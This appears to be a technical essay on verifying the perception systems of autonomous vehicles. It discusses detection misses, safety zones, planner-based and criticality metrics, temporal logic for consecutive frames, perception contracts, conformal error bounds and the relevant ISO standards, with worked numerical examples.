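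These misses also cluster. Two or more occur in 2.3 per cent of five-image sequences, whereas the overall miss rate within 80 m, about 2 per cent, would give only 0.4 per cent if misses were independent. SMIRK's design makes this worse, because once the cage has rejected an object, it rejects it in all later images. For the car in the braking example, such a rejection would be fatal, whatever the average miss rate. None of the 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian showed this failure, although four of them involved the construction worker.

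SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 drives and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. Braking made almost no difference, and a better detector would not have helped.

Two details affect how far the table can be trusted. First, Borg and colleagues count a miss only if the detector outputs no box at all. A box with an IoU below 0.5 counts as a false detection, even if it lies on the pedestrian and the car would be right to brake. Second, the 50 cm tolerance for position error can hardly include distance. At 80 m, one pixel of SMIRK's camera corresponds to about 9 cm sideways but, if the camera is 1.5 m above the road, to about 5 m along it. The tolerance is in effect only sideways, and the radar supplies the distance.

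### Zones around the car

SMIRK uses radar to select the objects that matter. On a busy street, the specification itself has to define which objects matter, or it will apply the same requirements to a pedestrian behind the car as to one in front.

The braking example defines a simple zone. The car needs 23 m and 2.8 s to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 4 m and one running at 4 m/s covers 11 m. A zone 23 m long that extends 11 m to each side of the car's path therefore contains everyone who could run in front of the car before it stops. The zone's length must also include the distance the car travels during the permitted misses.

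*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk et al.) takes its zones from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for the distances cars should keep, and penalizes every undetected object inside them. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung et al., 2022) uses a more general method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method starts from all combinations of positions and speeds in which the car and the other road user collide, and works backwards in small time steps. In each step it adds every combination from which the other road user can cause a collision whatever the car does. For a stationary obstacle and a car that can only brake, this gives the familiar rule that the gap must exceed speed² / (2 × deceleration).

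The resulting zone is *complete*, meaning it includes every obstacle that could be dangerous under the assumed motion. Topan and colleagues applied it to a detector from the nuScenes dataset's leaderboard and report that it captured dangerous errors better than a simpler baseline.

A complete zone is large because it must allow for anything the car and the other road user might do. If the car's next manoeuvre is known, the zone can be smaller. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (Topan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), zones for particular manoeuvres were up to 76 per cent smaller and still complete. In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues work out the worst threat each pedestrian could pose and relate it to the quality of the detection. According to *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian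 Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), their method uses a map to limit where the car can go and assumes that the car stays in its lane.

Zones are easy to include in a property for a verifier. Each object's annotated position and speed are fixed numbers, so engineers can decide before verification which objects are in the zone and require only those to be detected. This makes the query smaller and no harder. But an overly optimistic assumption, such as a walking speed of 1.5 m/s for a child who runs, removes that child from the property.

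### Letting the planner decide

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) measures how much a planner's plan changes when it is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. This method avoids defining zones.

Their planner is a neural network that divides the surroundings into cells 30 cm wide and predicts how likely the car is to be in each cell at 16 moments over the next four seconds. Let P_t be these probabilities at time t when the planner receives the true objects, and Q_t the probabilities when it receives the detected ones. The *planning KL-divergence* is

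PKL = sum over t and all cells x of P_t(x) × ln( P_t(x) / Q_t(x) )

The PKL is zero if the detections are perfect. As a simplified example, suppose the planner chooses between stopping and driving on at a single moment. With the true objects, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane, that probability drops to 0.1, and the PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If it misses a pedestrian on the far pavement, the probability might drop only from 0.9 to 0.88, which gives a PKL of 0.002.

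On nuScenes, the PKL penalized a detector more for missing close or fast vehicles than for missing distant or slow ones, while the dataset's own score penalized both almost equally. In scenes where the two measures disagreed, human judges agreed with the PKL 79 per cent of the time.

However, PKL measures how much the plan changes, and not every change is dangerous. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the probability of stopping rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the PKL is again 1.76, so a needless stop gets the same score as a collision. Averages can also hide rare errors. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes how a detector's PKL is reported as a mean and a median over all samples. The median does not change if the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of them.

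PKL scores also depend on the planner. A planner that ignores pedestrians produces the same plan whether or not the detector finds them, so every missed pedestrian has a PKL of zero. Philion and colleagues do not claim that their planner is perfect, and the position to which it gave the highest probability was on average 1.27 m from where the car actually went. They also assume that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends validating the planner first and comparing only scores from the same planner.

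Turning the PKL into a property would require including the planner, its logarithms and the NMS step before it in the query. Tanaka and colleagues' stopping rule is a planner simple enough to avoid this, since it only compares the bottom edge of the box with a fixed row.

### EPSM

In December 2025, Gamerdinger and colleagues proposed *EPSM*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the safety of object and lane detection. For each object, the object part multiplies *criticality* C, which measures how necessary it is to see the object, by the *severity* I of a collision with it.

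For vehicles, criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC):

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, this is 0.04 at a distance of 50 m, 0.73 at 30 m and 0.93 at 23 m. *EPSM* has similar formulas for near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and uses the highest value. Severity comes from formulas based on accident statistics. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, these give a 5 per cent risk of death and an 80 per cent risk of at least serious injury, which *EPSM* converts to a severity of 0.64.

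The object score is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where c is an object's criticality and w is C × I, presumably set to zero if the detector finds the object. The factors 16 and 4 are meant for the two most serious errors.

Suppose a pedestrian in the lane has a criticality of 1 and the nine other objects have a criticality of 0. If the detector misses only the pedestrian, the object score is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If it misses only one of the other objects, the score is 1. The F1 score is 0.95 in both cases.

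Gamerdinger and colleagues show the same contrast in a simulated accident, in which the detector misses a car approaching from the left. As the two cars get closer, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Over 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents, the average F1 for objects was 0.97 and the average object score was 0.70. They report that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios.

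These results show that the formula reacts as intended, but not how often real detectors make such errors. Instead of actual detectors, Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of the sensors that they had designed to produce dangerous misses.

The definition also has gaps. One of the formulas for near misses depends on how close the two objects will come. For an object on a collision course that distance is zero, so its criticality is almost 1 no matter how far off the collision is, and the formula for time to collision (TTC) has no effect. But criticality falls gradually in the simulated accident, which suggests that the program works differently from the definition. Pedestrians have a criticality of 1 within a circle whose radius is the distance they cover in four seconds, which is about 5 to 6 m at walking pace and zero for someone standing still. *EPSM* does not specify their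 criticality outside the circle. If they count as uncritical there, the pedestrian in the braking example would not matter until the car was far too close to stop.

*EPSM* also leaves out how long the detector needed to find an object, which the earlier score by Volk and colleagues included. Gamerdinger and colleagues removed this factor because it correlates strongly with whether a collision occurs. A single frame therefore gets the same score whether the detector has lost the pedestrian for one frame or for ten.

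### A requirement about consecutive frames

A specification that limits how long a pedestrian may disappear from the detections has to refer to several frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) develops Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for such requirements. It cites the fatal Uber accident in Tempe in 2018, where the sensors had detected the pedestrian but the software never classified her consistently and so could not predict her path.

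STPL works on a sequence of frames, each with a time stamp and a list of objects. Every object has an identifier and attributes such as its class, its box and its lidar points. The list may contain detections, annotations or both. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement that a nearby pedestrian may not vanish for more than k frames is

□ ∀g@x. [ near(g) → ◇ ( frame − x ≤ k ∧ ( ∃d. match(d, g) ∨ ¬near(g) ) ) ]

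The symbol □ means "at every frame" and ◇ means "now or at some later frame". ∀g@x selects each annotated pedestrian g and stores the current frame number as x, so that the formula can later count the frames that have passed. The whole formula means that whenever a pedestrian is near, some detection d must match them within the next k frames, unless by then they are no longer near.

Suppose k = 2 and the detector finds a pedestrian in frame 1, misses them in frames 2 and 3, finds them in frame 4 and misses them in frames 5, 6 and 7. The first gap is allowed, but the second violates the requirement because it lasts three frames.

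In the braking example, if "near" means within 30 m and "match" means that the estimated distance is at most 4.2 m too large, then k may be 2, as in the third row of the table. At a higher speed, all three values would have to change.

Limiting the length of each gap is not always enough. With k = 2, a detector may find the pedestrian in only every third frame. If the planner requires two detections in a row before braking, it never brakes. A limit of one miss in any five consecutive frames rules this out, and STPL can express such limits too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing a rule that an object must keep its class to "4 out of 5 frames".

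Some requirements can be checked without annotations. For example, an object should not change class or jump across the image between frames, and a three-dimensional box should contain at least one lidar point. In a street scene from KITTI, a detector turns a cyclist into a pedestrian in the third frame. Such rules are the counterpart of stability for a sequence of images, and they have the same weakness. They miss a pedestrian whom the detector never finds, because that pedestrian cannot change class or disappear. The result also depends on the software that assigns an identifier to each object. If it gives a pedestrian a new identifier after a gap, a rule against disappearing is violated even though the detector has found the pedestrian again.

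### Checking a recording and proving a video

Checking the formula on a recording is easy because the detector has already processed the images. The program only reads lists of boxes and keeps one counter per pedestrian, which it resets whenever a detection matches. More complicated formulas can take much longer because the program has to compare many combinations of objects and frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a part of STPL that a program can check in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They also used the logic to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

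Without the deadline of k frames, the requirement "the detector finds the pedestrian eventually" could never fail on a finite recording, because the detection might have come after the recording ended. With the deadline, the check gives a result for each gap after at most k further frames, unless the gap is still open when the recording stops.

A proof has to cover videos that nobody has recorded, and some misses can occur in a row only if the frames change independently. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame only if that frame is more than 5 per cent brighter than recorded, and in the next only if it is more than 5 per cent darker. Both misses can occur under flickering shade, which can brighten one frame and darken the next, but not if the sun brightens or darkens all frames equally.

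When the frames vary independently, single-image results are enough, because a gap of k + 1 frames is possible if and only if k + 1 consecutive images each have a counterexample. When the frames vary together, the verifier has to look for one change that makes the detector fail in all of them. For k = 2, this takes three copies of the network in one query. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such a query, but it is much harder to solve than three separate queries.

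Even then, the proof covers only altered versions of one recorded drive. If the detector finds the pedestrian one frame later than in the recording, the car brakes later, and every image after that shows the pedestrian from closer up. To cover those images, the property would also have to describe how the car responds, how the pedestrian moves and how the camera turns the new scene into pixels.

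## What does a proof about single images add to a claim about driving?

Brückner and colleagues proved for all 50 images in one test that a small YOLOv3 keeps a good box on the runway when the brightness changes by up to 0.3. Suppose a carmaker had the same result for 50 street images, each showing a pedestrian, and wanted to conclude that its car brakes for pedestrians. It would still have to show four things:

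1. The 50 images represent the conditions in which the car drives.
2. The perturbation set contains the changes that occur there.
3. The condition on the output limits a physical error, such as the error in distance.
4. Good behaviour on single frames keeps the car safe over a whole drive.

The proof itself supports none of them.

### Fifty images the detector already got right

If 50 images drawn at random from a large collection all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of the collection would pass. Here, however, the collection contains only images that the network handled correctly before any change, a selection that Brückner and colleagues describe as standard practice in verification. To get the share of all images that would pass, one has to multiply by the share that the detector gets right unaltered. Brückner and colleagues' SSD detector was robust on 40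 of 50 images at a brightness change of 0.1. If it were right on 90 per cent of unaltered images (an assumed figure), the certified share of all images would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

The image collections also cover few conditions. The 40 runway images that Cohen and colleagues used are all synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport, in clear weather and from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. On a road, five conditions with three levels each (for example, light, rain, traffic, road type and the pedestrian's distance) give 243 combinations, several times the number of images in the test.

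Even in a perfectly representative sample, the share of images that are certified is not the probability of a safe drive. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians and takes 100 images of each, and the detector fails on 1 per cent of the images. If it fails once per pedestrian, the car probably brakes in time for all of them. If the same 1,000 failures cover every image of ten pedestrians, the car hits those ten. The share can also understate safety, because an image can fail certification due to a brightness change that rarely occurs.

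### The next frame

At 50 km/h and ten images a second, the car moves 1.4 m between images. The pedestrian at 30 m grows from 57 to 59 pixels, and the feet move from 50 to 52 pixels below the horizon. Pixels change all along the outline, so the two images differ by more than brightness. A proof about the first image therefore doesn't apply to the second, even in perfect weather.

The perturbation set could include shifts and changes of scale, but the reference box would then have to move with the pedestrian. Shifting or scaling a photograph also can't show what comes into view when the pedestrian turns or a parked van stops blocking the camera.

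### Starting from the controller

The last two items on the list, physical error and whole drives, are easier to handle by starting with the controller. Engineers first work out how much error the controller can tolerate in each state of the car, then require perception to stay within that limit. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) trace this separation of controller and perception requirements to *Robust guarantees for perception-based control* by Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye (2020). In that approach, engineers design the controller for true values and make it robust to a bounded error in the estimates.

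Let I be a set of safe states, such as all positions inside the lane, and e(x) the error allowed in state x. The two requirements are

controller: for every x in I and every estimate within e(x) of the truth, the next state is also in I
perception: for every x in I and every environment, the estimate is within e(x) of the truth

If both hold, a car that starts in I is still in I after one frame, then after two, and so on for the whole drive. The set I is called an *invariant*. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) use the term *perception contract* for a condition that relates the truth to the acceptable estimates in this way. They prove that a system whose perception obeys the contract is safe, as long as the model of the car and its surroundings covers everything the real ones do.

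The choice of invariant matters a great deal. Take a controller that closes 5 per cent of the estimated distance to the lane centre in each frame, about the same as the 63 per cent a second used earlier. If the car is y metres from the centre and the estimate is wrong by v, then after one frame it is at

y − 0.05 × (y + v) = 0.95y − 0.05v

The car has 0.8 m of room on each side. It stays within that room only if 0.95|y| + 0.05|v| is at most 0.8, so |v| can be at most 16 − 19|y|. A stricter invariant, that the car never moves farther from the centre, limits |v| to |y|.

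| Distance from centre | Error allowed if the car must stay in its lane | Error allowed if it must never move outwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 16 m | 0 m |
| 0.4 m | 8.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

The 16 m figure is unrealistic because no real car moves 0.8 m sideways in a twentieth of a second. With the first invariant, one wild estimate is harmless when the car is in the middle of the lane, and the limit on error tightens as the car drifts. Astorga and colleagues describe this pattern for lane keeping. With the second invariant, perception must be perfect where the car is safest.

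### LaneNet in a simulated car

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, worked through a full example with a small electric vehicle in a simulator. LaneNet, a widely used lane detector, finds the pixels of the lane markings in an image of 512 by 256 pixels. Further software fits curves to them, projects the curves onto the road and computes the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading ψ relative to the lane. The controller steers by

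ψ + arctan(K × d / speed)

up to the steering limit, where K is a constant.

The lane is straight and 4 m wide, and the car starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction. The invariant is the stricter kind, requiring that the combined error √(d² + ψ²) never grow, where d is the distance from the centre in metres and ψ is the angle from the lane's direction in radians. This error is at most √(1.2² + 0.26²) ≈ 1.23 at the start, so the car can never be more than 1.23 m from the centre.

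They divided the possible positions and headings into 40, 80 or 160 cells and treated each one separately:

1. They ran LaneNet on simulated images from the cell and fitted a linear formula to its answers. This captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
2. An optimization program searched for the estimate closest to the formula's prediction that would make the controller increase the combined error. Every estimate closer than that is safe, so the safe estimates form a disc around the prediction.
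3. CBMC, a program that checks C code, confirmed that the actual controller code preserves the invariant for all estimates in the discs.
4. They collected at least 300 test images per cell, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and counted how often LaneNet's estimate lay in the disc.

Steps 2 and 3 took only seconds per cell and ended in a proof, whereas step 4 is a measurement. In parts of the state space more than 90 per cent of LaneNet's estimates were in the disc, but around the lane centre hardly any were, and for some cells no safe disc existed. This is because the invariant allows almost no error near the centre (see the last column of the table above). Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap unimportant because a centred car is safe. Astorga and colleagues removed the cause by requiring the car to approach the centre only when it is far enough away.

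With 300 images, we can be 90 per cent confident that the true share is no more than 0.062 below the measured one. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so with 160 cells the statement could be wrong for about 16 of them. To be 90 per cent confident about all 160 at once, the margin would have to be 0.11. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against interpreting the share as a probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how their uniform sample of positions and scenes relates to what a real car encounters.

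The proof also uses a lenient definition of "unsafe". The car counts as leaving the lane only when the centre of its front axle reaches the line, 2 m from the middle of the lane. A car 1.9 m wide already has a wheel on the line when it is 1.05 m from the middle, so staying within the 1.23 m in the proof would not be enough to keep it in its lane.

### The half that nobody has proved

The perception requirement covers every image the camera could take in a given state, and no formula describes that set. Astorga and colleagues conclude that engineers can test whether a network satisfies its contract but cannot prove it. The tests require places where other sensors measure the true position, and the results hold only for similar conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated landing, limits its guarantee to cases in which the car or aircraft meets the same distribution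 of conditions as when the contract was constructed. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, address this limitation by using contracts to find the range of conditions in which a vision-based system stays stable.

A failure of this half can affect how the car drives. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a simulated cruise control that gets its distance to the car ahead from YOLO and its lane position from LaneNet. Since the car does not know its true state while driving, they inverted the contract by training a second network on recorded errors. This network takes each estimate and outputs the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this prevented the violation in 33 and made the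 corrected drives 2.8 per cent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 violations to states that the learned set did not include. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, landed a real quadcopter using a similar learned set, and the same task failed without it.

### Which properties fit an error bound

An error bound is stated in the controller's units, so it connects well with some output properties and badly with others. For the pedestrian at 30 m and a car in its lane:

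| Proved against the ground truth | What follows for the controller |
|---|---|
| Estimated lateral offset within 0.2 m | An error of at most 0.2 m |
| Estimated distance within 3 m | An error of at most 3 m |
| Bottom edge 45.5 to 55.5 pixels below the horizon | A distance of 27 to 33 m, on a flat road with a level camera |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | A distance of 14 to 69 m, under the same assumptions |
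| 99 per cent of pixels correct | No limit on any distance |

An IoU guarantee gives a bound on the estimate's error, but few controllers could use it. A stability proof limits only how far the output moves from its value on the clean image, so bounding the total error requires adding the error on the clean image. If the detector outputs no box, there is no estimate to compare with e(x), so the no-miss property remains a separate requirement.

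### Bounds from recorded errors

*Conformal prediction* derives an error limit from recorded errors without any model of the images. It sorts N recorded errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. A new error will be no larger than this limit with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 errors and α = 1 per cent, the limit is the 990th error. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails if, for example, engineers record the errors in summer and the car drives in snow.

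Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable, because a detector that fails on one frame is likely to fail on the next. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore reduce each drive to its largest error and compare whole drives. Since errors depend on where the car is, they repeat this for each of several regions and divide the permitted failure rate among them. This gives an error bound e(x) that holds throughout a new drive with a chosen probability. A separate program then computes every position the car could reach if the errors stay within e(x).

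Geng and colleagues applied an extended version to a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. They used 1,000 runs to choose nine regions, another 1,000 to set the error bounds and 2,000 to test them. The errors stayed within the bounds in 97.5 per cent of the test runs, above the target of 95 per cent. As long as the errors stay within those bounds, the car never comes closer than about 21 cm to a wall. Verifying this for five seconds of driving took 212 hours of computation. In a second test, a network located a toy car from images. Using seven regions made the reachable sets 21 per cent smaller in total than with the best bounds that depended on time alone.

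A guarantee of 95 per cent per corner allows one corner in twenty to fall outside it. The method can give a stricter guarantee, but it needs correspondingly more data. A failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 recorded drives. All of them must use the same controller, because a different one would take the car to different positions.

The procedure is simpler for bounding boxes. For each of 999 pedestrians, engineers record the factor by which the predicted box must grow to contain the annotated one. They then enlarge every future box by the 990th smallest factor, which gives at least a 99 per cent probability of covering a new pedestrian. This requires no assumption about the shape of the factors' distribution, unlike the average plus six standard deviations that Schuster and colleagues considered. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal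 mAP* applies this method, called conformal prediction, to runways.

A missed pedestrian would need an infinite factor. If the detector misses ten of the 999, the 990th factor is infinite and no finite enlargement gives the guarantee. If the engineers leave missed pedestrians out, the guarantee covers only those the detector finds. The 99 per cent is also an average over all pedestrians, so if one in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the enlarged boxes could fail to cover any wheelchair user and the guarantee could still hold.

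Perturbation sets leave out variety in clothing, posture and weather, while conformal prediction covers as much of this variety as the recordings contain. A proof over a perturbation set rules out every failure within the set, but it covers only changes to one photograph.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle and support them with a structured argument. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023,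 describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and is not specific to vehicles.

None of these editions prescribes an IoU threshold, a share of stable pixels or a lateral tolerance. Developers who follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 choose the property and the perturbation set, so they could follow it and still prove only that a wrong prediction is stable. In ISO/PAS 8800, requirements for the component are derived from requirements for the vehicle, and an error bound is derived in the same direction.

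### Why prove anything about single images?

The best argument for local proofs is that they find failures that ordinary tests miss. The SSD detector of Brückner and colleagues got all 50 unaltered runway images right, but the verifier found that a brightness change of at most 0.1 can make it fail on ten of them. The verifier also proved that no brightness change in that range makes the detector fail on the other 40, which no number of test images could prove.

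Hsieh and colleagues object that a failed local proof may mean little for the car. Many perturbation sets include artificial patterns that a camera is unlikely to record, and a controller can often cope with an occasional wrong estimate. This objection is strongest for noise that changes every pixel independently and weaker for brightness, which changes on a road and may stay at a harmful level for many frames.

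Local proofs would add more if they used the controller's error bound as their output condition. In step 4 of the LaneNet example, each test image shows only that one estimate lies in the safe disc. A verifier could instead try to prove that the estimate stays in the disc for every brightness change up to 0.1. If it succeeded on 300 random images from a cell, one could be 95 per cent confident that the same holds for at least 99 per cent of scenes drawn in the same way from that cell. Engineers would no longer need to sample brightness changes within that range, but they would still need to sample road surfaces, shadows and other traffic. LaneNet was far larger than the networks verifiers could handle in 2022, so a first attempt would need a smaller lane estimator.
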